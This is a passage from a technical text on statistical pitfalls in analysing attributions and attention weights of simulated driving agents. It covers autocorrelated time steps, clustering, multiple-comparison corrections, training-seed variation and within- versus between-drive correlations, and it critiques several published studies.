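The simplest way is to calculate *one value per episode*, such as the average credit to the gap, and apply an ordinary test to them. This suits questions about a typical drive, because every episode counts equally. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used this approach to compare driving agents' performance rather than their attributions. One version of each agent received an additional input, a prediction of how soon the car would crash or leave the road. Both versions drove through the same 1,000 recorded scenes, and each scene contributed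 one pair of results per measure. They applied a *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether positive or negative ones predominate. This test suits crash penalties, because a few terrible drives can dominate their average.

Pairing also makes comparisons more precise. If two agents' results vary equally and correlate at 0.5 across scenes, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

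One value per episode works less well if episodes differ greatly in length, or if the event of interest is missing from many of them. An episode without a change to the left has no average credit for changing left. *Clustered standard errors* are better for an average over all decisions in which each decision counts equally. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests of language models that ask several questions about the same passage. With decisions in place of questions and episodes in place of passages, the formula is approximately

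$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{e}\Big(\sum_{t \in e}(\phi_{e,t} - \bar\phi)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one episode $e$. Independent deviations largely cancel out, leaving a result close to the ordinary standard error. If the deviations all have the same sign, they accumulate, and the whole episode counts as a single observation. In three cases from real language-model tests, Miller found that clustering increased the standard error by factors of 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05.

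In an invented example, four drives have ten decisions each. The gap gets a credit of 0.3 in every decision of two drives and 0.1 in every decision of the other two.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 separate decisions | 0.016 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Clustered by drive | 0.050 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| One average per drive | 0.058 | 0.02 to 0.38 |

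The last interval is the widest because the t-test accounts for the uncertainty in estimating spread from only four values. The simple clustered formula does not, so its intervals are too narrow when there are few episodes. With a hundred drives of equal length, the two methods would nearly agree.

*Resampling whole episodes*, also known as a cluster bootstrap, is useful for statistics with no convenient standard-error formula, such as an input's rank or the share of decisions in which its credit exceeds 0.2. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages. From 100 recorded episodes, the analyst draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form an approximate confidence interval. Drawing individual decisions instead would repeat the original error of treating them as independent. For a single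 long drive, the analyst can cut the record into blocks much longer than the correlation lasts and resample those.

*Mixed-effects models* are most useful when the data have several levels or when the analyst wants to know how much episodes differ. A basic one is

$$\phi_{e,t} = \mu + u_e + \varepsilon_{e,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $u_e$ is the episode's offset from it, and $\varepsilon_{e,t}$ is what remains for each decision. Further terms can represent the road layout or the training run. The model rests on more assumptions than the other methods, usually including bell-curved offsets. It also needs an explicit term for autocorrelation, because a constant offset cannot represent the resemblance between one second and the next.

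A p-value can change greatly depending on what counts as one observation. In 16 of their drives, Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that the attention weight on other vehicles rose by 77 per cent from low-risk to high-risk moments, with a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. A two-sided test that only counted how many of 16 independent drives showed a rise could not give a p-value below about 0.00003. The published value evidently comes from treating time steps a tenth of a second apart as separate observations. The researchers had also picked these drives because attention and risk rose together in them, which made an increase likely.

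A workable procedure for a simulated driving agent is:

1. Run at least a hundred episodes with different random traffic, preferably many short ones instead of a few long ones.
2. Calculate the statistic separately for each episode and plot the values, so that a few unusual drives do not go unnoticed.
3. Take the confidence interval from the variation between episodes, using clustered errors or resampling if one value per episode does not fit the question.
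4. If only one long drive exists, measure the autocorrelation of the attributions and correct the standard error.
5. Report the number of episodes next to the number of decisions.

Recorded scenes also need checking, because several may come from the same street or the same hour. If they do, the analysis should treat each street or recording session as one independent unit.

### Significance and size

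Even a correct p-value does not measure the size of an effect. The policy is a fixed function and the simulator can produce any amount of traffic, so more driving can shrink the standard error as far as computing resources allow. An input's average credit in a neural network is rarely exactly zero, so with enough driving nearly every input becomes significant. The p-value then mostly reflects how long the simulation ran. An analyst should therefore report the size of the average credit with a confidence interval, and compare it with a threshold chosen before looking at the results.

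Suppose the average credit must exceed 0.05 to matter. An interval from 0.06 to 0.09 shows that it is large enough, and an interval from 0.01 to 0.03 shows that it is too small, which is also a useful finding. An interval from 0.03 to 0.07 leaves the question open because it includes 0.05, but more episodes could settle it.

The threshold should come from the driving task. An acceleration difference of 0.1 metres per second squared, sustained for 5 seconds, changes a car's position by 1.25 metres. If that distance doesn't matter in the traffic under study, neither does an attribution of 0.1 to the acceleration. The highway study tested against a threshold of 0.03 but gave no reason of this kind for it.

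Standardised effect sizes, which have no units, are harder to interpret. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report $r = |z|/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is the test statistic and $n$ the sample size. (This $r$ is not the autocorrelation.) For one agent, the additional input raised the success rate from 81 to 90 per cent, and they report an effect size of 0.85, which they class as large. An $r$ of 0.85 cannot come from all 1,000 scenes. Even if 90 scenes changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, $z$ would be $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5, and $r$ would be 0.30. Perhaps the calculation counted only the scenes in which the two versions had different results. The difference in success rate, nine percentage points, is clearer because it does not leave readers to work out which scenes were counted.

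### Testing many inputs at once

With 30 input features and six manoeuvres, an analyst could run 180 tests. Even if every null hypothesis is true, about nine of them will be significant at the 0.05 level on average. A report that lists only the significant inputs would then present these false positives as findings.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a p-value must be below 0.05/180, or about 0.00028, to count as significant. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent, however the tests depend on one another. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/180, the next smallest with 0.05/179 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

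The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position $k$, that is no greater than $0.05\,k/180$. All results up to that position count as significant. If the 40th p-value is 0.010, it passes, because its limit is 0.011. The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings at or below 5 per cent, so a list of 40 might contain about two. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Attributions may not qualify, because completeness forces one input's credit down when another's goes up and the output stays the same. For 180 tests, a variant that is valid under any dependence divides the limits by a further 5.8.

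Bonferroni or Holm is appropriate when a single false claim could do serious harm, as in a safety report. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for drawing up a list of inputs to examine further. Simulated episodes are easy to produce, so another, cleaner option is to search for patterns in one set of episodes and then test only the few interesting ones in a new set.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each comparison addressed a separate research question. Their two results tables contain 40 tests of crash costs and success rates, of which 29 are significant. Chance alone would produce about two significant results, so most of these differences are probably real, though some are for the worse.

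None of these corrections fixes p-values that ignore autocorrelation. If all 180 series resembled the five-hour example and every null hypothesis were true, uncorrected two-sided tests would produce about 87 false positives instead of nine. Bonferroni correction would still leave about 34.

### One trained network or several

More driving also doesn't show how the agent would behave if the engineers trained it again. Training starts from random numbers and involves random exploration, so a second run with the same reward and settings produces a different network. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that behave in qualitatively different ways after training under identical conditions.

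*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that significance within a single run can be misleading. It trained policies that reason before they act, using two rewards and three random seeds for each, and measured how much the behaviour depended on the reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the first reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the second. Every run was statistically significant by itself, yet the effect changed sign between seeds under the first reward. The two averages differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054 if each run counts as one observation, so the experiment does not show that the rewards have different effects.

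Attributions can vary between training runs even when the decisions don't. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared pairs of networks trained separately on the same data. The networks in each pair gave the same answer for the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed poorly.

Some of that disagreement could come from the attribution method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that SHAP estimates for a fixed model can change with the random seed or the background sample, and that stability studies often confuse this variation with differences between models. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separated the two effects, using a different kind of explanation, for networks that analysed students in four online courses. Changing the network's seed altered the importance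 scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed, which made almost no difference in two of the courses. The speech networks and student models were not driving policies, but there is little reason to expect reinforcement learning to be more consistent.

Suppose an input's average credit varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and between episodes of the same network with one of 0.20. With $R$ networks and $E$ episodes for each, the standard error of the overall mean is

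$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{R} + \frac{0.20^2}{R\,E}}$$

A thousand episodes with one network give a standard error of 0.050 for training runs in general, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. Two hundred episodes with each of five networks give a standard error of 0.023 for the same amount of driving. Estimating the size of the first term also requires more than one network.

Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. It is irrelevant to a company that wants to release one particular network. A claim that a reward makes agents attend to other cars requires several networks trained with each reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared attention in networks that shared one starting seed. Sharing a seed does not remove the variation, because training soon diverges under a different reward, and another seed might have produced a different contrast.

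### Confidence intervals for average SHAP values

Analysts usually summarise SHAP values by averaging their sizes, which, as *φ-Table* (2025) observes, commonly produces a ranking without direction or uncertainty. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) derive confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared values. This is harder than it looks because they want to explain the world rather than a particular model.

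In their setting, each independent observation consists of inputs $X$ and an outcome $Y$, such as a patient's measurements and later health. The true relation $\mu_0(x)$, the average outcome for inputs $x$, is unknown. Simply fitting a model to the data and averaging the absolute values or squares of its SHAP values carries the model's errors directly into the average. The usual confidence interval would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, which is generally impossible.

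Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two corrections. For a randomly chosen pair of observations, $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$, they calculate

$$|\phi(X)|^p + \gamma(X)\,\big[\psi(X, X') - \phi(X)\big] + \alpha(X')\,\big[Y' - \mu(X')\big]$$

and average it over all pairs. The power $p$ is 1 for absolute values and 2 for squares, $\phi$ is the estimated SHAP value, and $\mu$ is the fitted model. The first bracket compares $\phi$ with $\psi$, the SHAP value calculated from the fitted model with $X'$ as the only baseline. The second compares the model's prediction with a real outcome. The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, which also have to be estimated, make the direct effects of small errors cancel, leaving only products of errors. If two estimates are each off by 0.1, what remains is of the order of 0.01.

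Absolute values add another problem, because these corrections fail at the sharp corner in the graph of $|u|$ at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$, which rounds off the corner. With $\beta = 20$, a credit of 0.2 stays almost unchanged and a credit of 0.01 becomes 0.002. As the sample grows, $\beta$ must increase fast enough for this distortion to disappear, but slowly enough to keep the curve smooth. If an input has no effect, the estimated variance shrinks towards zero. A fixed lower limit on the variance keeps the interval valid, though sometimes wider than necessary.

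The paper proves its theoretical results, but its experiments test a related method for learning individual SHAP values, not whether the intervals contain the true mean as often as they should.

A driving policy leaves no unknown relation to estimate, because an analyst can run it on any input and see its exact output. The second bracket is then zero, and with exact SHAP values the first averages to zero over the baselines, leaving the simple mean. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) makes a similar point for medical prediction: once the trained model is fixed, SHAP values from independent test cases are also independent, so standard tests apply. These tests do not cover the uncertainty from training. Successive moments of a drive are not independent test cases, however, so Whitehouse and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to them. For exact attributions from a known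 policy, it is enough to average the values within each episode and compute an ordinary confidence interval from those averages.

If the attributions are only estimates, mean absolute values also count the estimation error as credit, which biases them upwards. With bell-curved noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05, the size of the bias depends on the true credit:

| True credit in every decision | Expected mean absolute value |
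|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

Large attributions are hardly affected, but the ranking of minor inputs may mostly reflect which inputs have the noisiest attributions. More driving data narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

Reducing the noise takes more computation per decision, with more baselines or more orders in which to reveal the inputs. Merrick and Taly show how to measure both sources of noise together, by drawing a new baseline and new orders each time and calculating the spread of the resulting attributions. Mean squared values are biased because squaring a noisy estimate adds the variance of the noise. Estimating each attribution twice with separate random draws and multiplying the two results removes this bias, since independent errors average out in the product. Each estimate needs fresh baselines, because a shared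 background sample can push both estimates in the same direction.

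## Why pooling different drives can mislead

A correct standard error doesn't help if the statistic measures the wrong thing. Correlations over many drives can easily do so, because drives differ in more ways than the one under study.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a driving network puts more attention weight on other cars as a collision becomes more likely. The analyst scores risk from 0 to 1 and records two moments from each of two invented drives:

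| Drive | Risk | Weight on other cars |
|---|---|---|
| City | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| City | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Motorway | 0 | 0.05 |
| Motorway | 0.2 | 0.07 |

Within each drive, the weight rises with risk, and the *within-episode correlation* between them is 1. The *pooled correlation*, over all four moments together, is about −0.6, because the motorway has lower risk and higher weights than the city. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the network puts less weight on other cars when risk is higher, which is false in both drives.

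Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) repeats the example that coffee could make everyone who drinks it more neurotic even if heavy coffee drinkers are less neurotic than other people.

Pooling can also produce a correlation that is absent within each drive. Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, simulated four people with 20 pairs of measurements each. The two measurements were unrelated within each person but shared that person's baseline level. No individual correlation exceeded 0.14 in size, yet the pooled correlation was 0.98. Two attributions that are both high on motorways and low in cities would correlate in pooled drives for the same reason.

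### Where the pooled figure comes from

The pooled correlation mixes the relation inside drives with the relation between their averages:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{B_x B_y}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

$B_x$ and $B_y$ are the shares of each quantity's variance that lie between drives. The between-drive correlation uses the drives' averages, and the within-drive correlation uses what remains after subtracting those averages. In the example, 90 per cent of the variance in risk and 69 per cent of the variance in weight lie between drives, so the formula gives 0.79 × (−1) + 0.18 × 1 = −0.61. If the network had ignored risk within each drive and the variance shares had been the same, the pooled correlation would still have been −0.79. The pooled correlation therefore contains little information about how the network responds to risk.

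*Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* (Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of weighted sum for correlations across people. In its example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but each person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

### One correlation per drive

The remedy is to compute a correlation $\rho_i$ for each drive $i$ and then average over the $n$ drives. Benabdelouahad and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation and average it with *Fisher's z-transform*:

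$$z_i = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho_i}{1-\rho_i}, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{e^{2\bar z}-1}{e^{2\bar z}+1}$$

The Fisher transform stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where estimated correlations scatter unevenly because they cannot go past those limits. It turns correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 into 0.10 and 1.47. The transformed values average 0.79, which transforms back to 0.66, whereas the plain average of the original correlations is 0.50. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* notes that plain averages are biased towards zero and Fisher averages away from it.

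For independent samples, $z_i$ has a variance of about $1/(N_i - 3)$, where $N_i$ is the number of samples in the drive. But successive moments of a drive are not independent, and Afyouni, Smith and Nichols point out in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (2019) that the transform then fails to stabilise the variance. It is safer to calculate the confidence interval from the spread of the $z_i$ across drives and transform its two ends back. That spread also includes real differences between drives, which Dowding and Haufe recommend allowing for by default.

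The method cannot compute a correlation for a drive in which risk never changes. A correlation of exactly 1 has an infinite $z$, so these formulas do not work for the four-point example.

Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe an alternative that works in this case. It fits a straight line to each drive, with the same slope for all drives but a separate intercept for each. In their invented data on ten people with five measurements each, this gave a correlation of 0.96, while the correlation between the ten people's averages was 0.13. A single slope describes the data badly if the trend rises in some drives and falls in others, so Bakdash and Marusich recommend plotting every line.

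### Three rewards and fifty recorded scenes

In June 2026, Benabdelouahad and colleagues applied the within-episode method to agents trained with *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), driving software built on recorded traffic. The test scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The simulator replays one second of the recording before the agent takes over, and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths without reacting to the agent.

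The *basic* agent has the simplest reward, which subtracts 1 for a collision or other violation. The *minimal* agent also gains 0.2 for each step of progress and loses 0.2 when off its route. The *complete* agent has further terms for comfort and speeding, and a penalty based on the *time to collision* (TTC), the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed its velocity:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.2\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)$$

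This penalty starts when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. In the analysis, risk is 1 − TTC/3, limited to between 0 and 1, where TTC is the time to collision with the most threatening vehicle.

The network's 280 input elements fall into five groups. The table shows each group's share of the elements and its average attention weight. The combined figures for the policy's own car and the traffic lights are what remains after subtracting the other groups.

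| Group | Elements | Share of elements | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 200 | 71% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other road users | 40 | 14% | not given | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Route ahead | 10 | 4% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Own car and traffic lights | 30 | 11% | not given | 19.6% | 25.9% |

For the complete agent, the pooled correlation between risk and the weight on other road users was 0.088 over 3,676 time steps. The average correlation within episodes was 0.291, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.125 to 0.442, over the 31 scenes in which risk varied enough. The weight on the road tended to fall as risk rose, with an interval from −0.287 to −0.003. The weights add up to 1, so when one group's weight rises, at least one other group's weight must fall.

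Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that the weight on the route follows the navigation reward, and that the time-to-collision penalty creates a "vigilance prior", a higher weight on other road users even when there is no threat of a collision.

### Comparing 0.088 with 0.291

Benabdelouahad and colleagues say the pooled figure is too low by a factor of 3.3. But part of that gap comes from filtering the scenes, because the pooled figure covers all 50, while the within-episode figure covers only the 31 in which the standard deviation of risk exceeded 0.2.

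The filter tends to raise the correlation even if the network responds the same way everywhere. Suppose the weight on other cars rises by 0.05 as risk goes from 0 to 1, and also fluctuates for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation is about 0.24 in a drive where risk has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.60 where it has a standard deviation of 0.3. Reporting the slope for each drive as well would help, because it is 0.05 in both cases.

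A fair comparison would compute both figures for the same 31 scenes. One correlation in the study, 0.262, may indicate how much the filter matters. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report it when checking that risk does not simply coincide with more vehicles nearby, and adjusting for the number of vehicles lowered it to 0.247. They do not say how they obtained the 0.262. If it is a pooled correlation over the 31 scenes, the filter explains most of the gap. But it could also be a plain average of the within-episode correlations, which would not show the filter's effect.

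Choosing scenes with varying risk is legitimate. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, accept selection that would be independent of the result if there were no effect, and this filter does not favour positive correlations over negative ones. However, the figure of 0.291 applies only to scenes in which risk changed a lot, not to driving in general.

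The interval around 0.291 looks sound. Treating the time steps as independent would have given an interval from about 0.25 to 0.33. The published interval is roughly four times as wide, so it evidently reflects the variation between scenes. The study's best-supported result is that, in this network, the weight on other road users tends to rise with risk during a drive.

The accompanying figure that 80.6 per cent of the scenes are individually significant is much weaker, because it apparently does treat neighbouring time steps as independent. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, give the effective sample size for a correlation between two series of length $n$:

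$$\nu = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\,\gamma_k}$$

Here $\rho_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the autocorrelations of the two series at a shift of $k$ steps. If we assume that both decay with a time constant of one second, the 80 steps of a full drive are equivalent to about 8.5 independent steps. A correlation would then have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, instead of 0.22. Even if risk and weight were unrelated, about 60 per cent of the scenes would appear significant without the correction.

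### Scenes chosen by their result

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.522 for 16 "risk-reactive" scenes, with an interval from 0.456 to 0.582. They selected these scenes because their correlations were above 0.3, so the average had to be above 0.3. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis, because the random fluctuations that help a case get selected also inflate the result.

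The effect can be large. Suppose risk and weight were unrelated in all 31 scenes, with 8.5 effective samples in each. About seven scenes would still pass the 0.3 threshold by chance, and their average correlation would be about 0.5, close to the published 0.522. The study found 16 such scenes, which suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. But the 0.522 adds no evidence for this beyond the average over all 31 scenes.

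The same selection affects the 77 per cent rise in the weight on other road users, from 3.9 per cent at low risk to 6.8 per cent at high risk.

Choosing one striking scene as an illustration has a similar effect. In the scene the study shows in most detail, each element describing another road user gets five to eight times the weight of a road element during danger. That scene is unusual, because even in its calm moments other road users get 14.4 per cent of the weight, compared with an average of 5.6 per cent over all scenes. At the average weights, an element describing another road user gets about half as much as a road element.

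An analyst could look for a feature that the strongly responding scenes share, such as a junction or a car cutting in, and then measure the correlation in new scenes with that feature. Rerunning the same scenes with a slightly different start would not be enough, because the recorded traffic would repeat and so would many of the coincidences.

Leaving out failed drives, as Bellotti and colleagues did in their highway study, also selects drives by outcome. If an agent crashes because its network barely responds to the car ahead, the remaining drives will make the response look more reliable than it is.

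### Higher weights in calm moments

The evidence for the vigilance prior comes from moments with risk below 0.2, when no collision is less than 2.4 seconds away. In 26 scenes, both the minimal and the complete agent had enough of these moments to compare. The complete agent put more weight on other road users in 16 of those scenes, by an average of 151 per cent.

That average leaves out the ten scenes in which the gap was absent or reversed. The count of 16 out of 26 is also compatible with chance, because a fair coin tossed 26 times gives a split at least this uneven about 33 per cent of the time.

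Averaging percentages exaggerates the gap further. If one agent has weights of 0.04 and 0.02 in two scenes and the other has 0.02 and 0.04, their average weights are equal. But the first agent's weight is 100 per cent higher in one scene and 50 per cent lower in the other, which averages to 25 per cent higher. In one scene of the study, the weights were 0.042 and 0.006, a gap of 564 per cent. The difference between them is 0.036, smaller than the difference of 0.067 in another scene where the gap is only 86 per cent. Over all 50 scenes and all levels of risk, the complete agent's average weight on other road users is about a third higher than the minimal agent's.

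The classification of moments as calm may also be unreliable. The study's formula for closing speed uses the two vehicles' speeds and headings, but not which one is in front. Taken literally, it gives a high risk when the agent pulls away from a slower car behind it, and no risk when a faster car approaches from behind. The software may handle these cases correctly, but the text contains no explanation of how.

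Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that the two agents drive differently and therefore meet different situations. Feeding the same recorded observations to both networks would give a cleaner comparison. This is already possible at the first moment of each scene, since both agents start from the same replayed second. The study reports that the gap is present from the first time step, but it shows this for three scenes picked from the 16. It would be easy to test the first moment of all 50.

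A higher weight on other road users was not associated with safer driving here. The complete agent ended 8 of the 50 drives early by colliding or leaving the road, and the minimal agent ended none. If both were equally safe, all eight failures would fall on the same agent less than 1 per cent of the time. The complete agent fails in fewer than 3 per cent of scenes in the full validation set, so a typical sample of 50 would include about one failure.

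### Reward or training luck

The attention analysis covers only one trained network per reward, so its results can't separate the effect of the reward from variation between training runs, even though the agents share a starting seed. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report accuracy over three seeds per reward, so they apparently have the additional networks needed to check this.

The rewards are also not entirely clear. The basic and minimal agents came from Charraut and colleagues, who give the off-route penalty as 0.6, not 0.2. Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete agent themselves, and it differs from the minimal one by three reward terms. Even many training runs could not show that the time-to-collision penalty, rather than the terms for speed or comfort, caused a difference between the two agents.

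A reward term also may not produce the behaviour it rewards. In Charraut and colleagues' experiments, adding a comfort bonus and an incentive to drive at the speed limit lowered the comfort score from 50 to 35 per cent. They suspect the speed incentive outweighed the bonus.

The weight on the route falls from 33.5 per cent in the minimal agent to 16.4 per cent in the complete agent, a large difference that may well persist across more training runs. The amount of navigation reward does not explain it, because both agents have the same navigation terms in their rewards. The complete agent's additional terms may have made navigation relatively less important. Of the 17.1 percentage points that the route lost, 9.4 went to the road, 6.3 to the agent's own car and traffic lights, and only 1.4 to other road users. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty mainly redirected weight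 towards possible collisions.

The basic agent's 7.1 per cent is the least reliable of the three figures. It comes from three scenes with 157 time steps, although the study's introduction describes the comparison as covering 50 scenes for each agent. Two of the three drives ended in crashes. This agent succeeds in 96.7 per cent of validation scenes, and at that rate it would fail in two or more of three random scenes only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so these scenes are hardly typical. The figure is also about twice the route's 3.6 per cent share of the elements, so it is too high for Benabdelouahad and colleagues' description of it as "nearly irrelevant".

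The agents also encounter different parts of each scene. Charraut and colleagues report that agents with the basic reward travel on average 79 per cent as far along the route as the human driver did, and agents with the minimal reward travel 165 per cent as far. Some of the difference in weights may come from the different situations the agents reach.

### From attention weights to attributions

These results concern attention weights, but the statistical lesson also applies to attributions because their averages differ between drives too. An analyst can replace the attention weight with the attribution to the gap and use the same formulas.

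With attributions, the baseline is an additional source of differences between drives. Suppose a policy's output falls by 0.04 for every metre per second of speed, and the baseline is the legal speed on each road:

| Drive | Baseline speed (m/s) | Speed (m/s) | Credit to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 15 | 10 | 0.20 |
| City | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Motorway | 30 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Motorway | 30 | 30 | 0 |

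The correlation between speed and its credit is −1 in each drive but only −0.32 when the drives are pooled, although the policy responds to speed the same way in every drive. Computing correlations within drives removes this problem, but it does not remove the correlation that integrated gradients always produces for a weighted sum.

Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk's pooled correlation of 0.065 between speed and the credit given to the speed-limit ratio could therefore hide a stronger correlation within individual drives, or a mix of positive correlations in some drives and negative ones in others. They could recompute it for each drive without new simulations if they recorded which drive each sample came from.

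A positive correlation between risk and an attribution can mislead even within a single episode. Harder braking increases the total attribution to be divided among the inputs, so the attribution to other cars can grow with risk even if their share of the total stays the same.

### When the pooled figure is the right one

Kievit and colleagues stress that the right level of analysis depends on the question and on what causes what. For some questions about driving agents, the pooled correlation is the right one.

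Suppose engineers want an alarm to warn of danger whenever the attention weight on other cars exceeds a fixed threshold. In the four-point example, a threshold of 0.045 would set off the alarm throughout the safe motorway drive and never in the risky city drive. The engineers could anticipate this failure from the pooled correlation of −0.6. If they looked only at the within-episode correlations of 1, they might expect this alarm to work, though those correlations do show that an alarm based on changes during a drive might be useful.

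Some inputs, such as the number of lanes or the speed limit, hardly vary during a drive, so a correlation within a single drive would miss their effect. For these inputs, the analyst should compare the averages of different drives, preferably from simulations that assign the conditions at random. Otherwise, a difference between two-lane and four-lane roads might be due to heavier traffic on one of them.

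Correlations within a drive don't prove causation either. They rule out the influence of anything that stays constant during the drive, but not of things that change, such as speed, traffic and distance to the next junction. In one scene, the basic agent's weight on other road users had a correlation of 0.99 with risk over 39 steps, after which the drive ended early. Risk climbs steadily as a car heads for a collision, and anything else that climbs steadily will correlate with it almost perfectly.

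It is often best to report both the within-drive and between-drive correlations. *End-tidal CO2 responses and ventilatory correlates during voluntary hyperventilation*, a medical study of 30 people, reports the equivalent figures in one table, each with its own confidence interval. The correlation between the carbon dioxide in participants' breath and elapsed time was −0.643 within participants and 0.013 between them. A table for a driving agent could do the same for every input, using the same drives for both columns.

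### Drives that go the other way

In a minority of scenes, the complete agent placed less weight on other road users as risk rose. Benabdelouahad and colleagues count five such scenes out of 28, but elsewhere they report that 31 scenes had enough variation for this agent and 28 for the minimal agent. They attribute the reversals to real differences in how the network distributes its weights.

Whether that is right depends on how noisy each scene's correlation is. The published interval implies that the $z_i$ have a variance of about 0.24 between scenes. If the time steps were independent, noise would account for only about 0.01 of this, and the true correlation would be negative in roughly a quarter of scenes. With 8.5 effective samples per scene, noise would account for about 0.18, and the true correlation would be negative in only about a tenth of scenes, so most of the observed negative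 correlations could be due to chance.

The study also highlights five scenes in which the two agents' correlations have opposite signs. The clearest case is 0.61 for the complete agent and −0.39 for the minimal one. Another pair, 0.62 and −0.08, is hardly a reversal, since −0.08 over eight seconds is indistinguishable from zero. All five scenes come from the 16 that Benabdelouahad and colleagues chose because the complete agent's correlations were strongly positive. In such scenes, the other agent will usually have a lower correlation, and sometimes a negative one, even if the two agents are equally responsive on average. The study does not report how often the complete agent's correlation was negative while the minimal agent's was positive.

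A direct comparison would subtract the minimal agent's $z_i$ from the complete agent's in every scene where both values exist, then average the differences. If the interval for that average includes zero, a few striking contrasts are not evidence that the agents differ in general.

A report on a single agent should show the correlation for every drive, including those outside the main analysis, and count the positive and negative ones. It should also give the spread between drives, because an average of 0.29 could come from a network that responds mildly everywhere or from one that responds strongly in most drives and the wrong way in some. The second network is more worrying for safety. An analyst who suspects this pattern should examine each drive where the correlation is reversed, guess what those drives have in common, and test that guess on new drives.

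## Whether the policy relies on the inputs that receive credit

A policy *relies* on an input if changing only that input changes the policy's output. Suppose that, over hundreds of drives, the gap to the car ahead receives a large credit when the agent brakes, and the confidence interval allows for variation between drives. This result still doesn't show whether the agent would have braked differently at a different gap. Attributions give some evidence of reliance, but less than one might expect.

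### What a credit implies

Integrated gradients calculates an input's credit from the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the observation, so a non-zero credit proves that the output changes with that input somewhere on the line. But this may happen only at unrealistic mixtures of the baseline and the observation, so the input may still not matter in real traffic.

Similarly, a non-zero exact Shapley value computed with marginal hiding guarantees that replacing the input changed the output for at least one setting of the other inputs.

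A credit of zero proves nothing, and the sign of a credit doesn't show which way the output would move. Suppose the probability of a lane change depends only on proximity $x$, which is 0 for a distant car ahead and 1 for one that is almost touching:

$$f(x) = 4x(1-x)$$

The agent has no reason to overtake a distant car and no room to pull out from behind a very close one. The baseline is 0, which represents an empty road. With a single input, completeness requires the credit to equal $f(x) - f(0)$, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same result. The slope, $4 - 8x$, is the rate at which the probability changes as proximity increases.

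| Proximity | Credit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 |

The credit is zero at a proximity of 1, even though the policy is more sensitive to proximity there than anywhere else in the table. At 0.75 the credit is positive because the agent is more likely to change lanes than on an empty road, but moving closer would make a lane change less likely. The credit is the same at 0.25, where moving closer would make a lane change more likely.

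### Why credits do not reveal the local response

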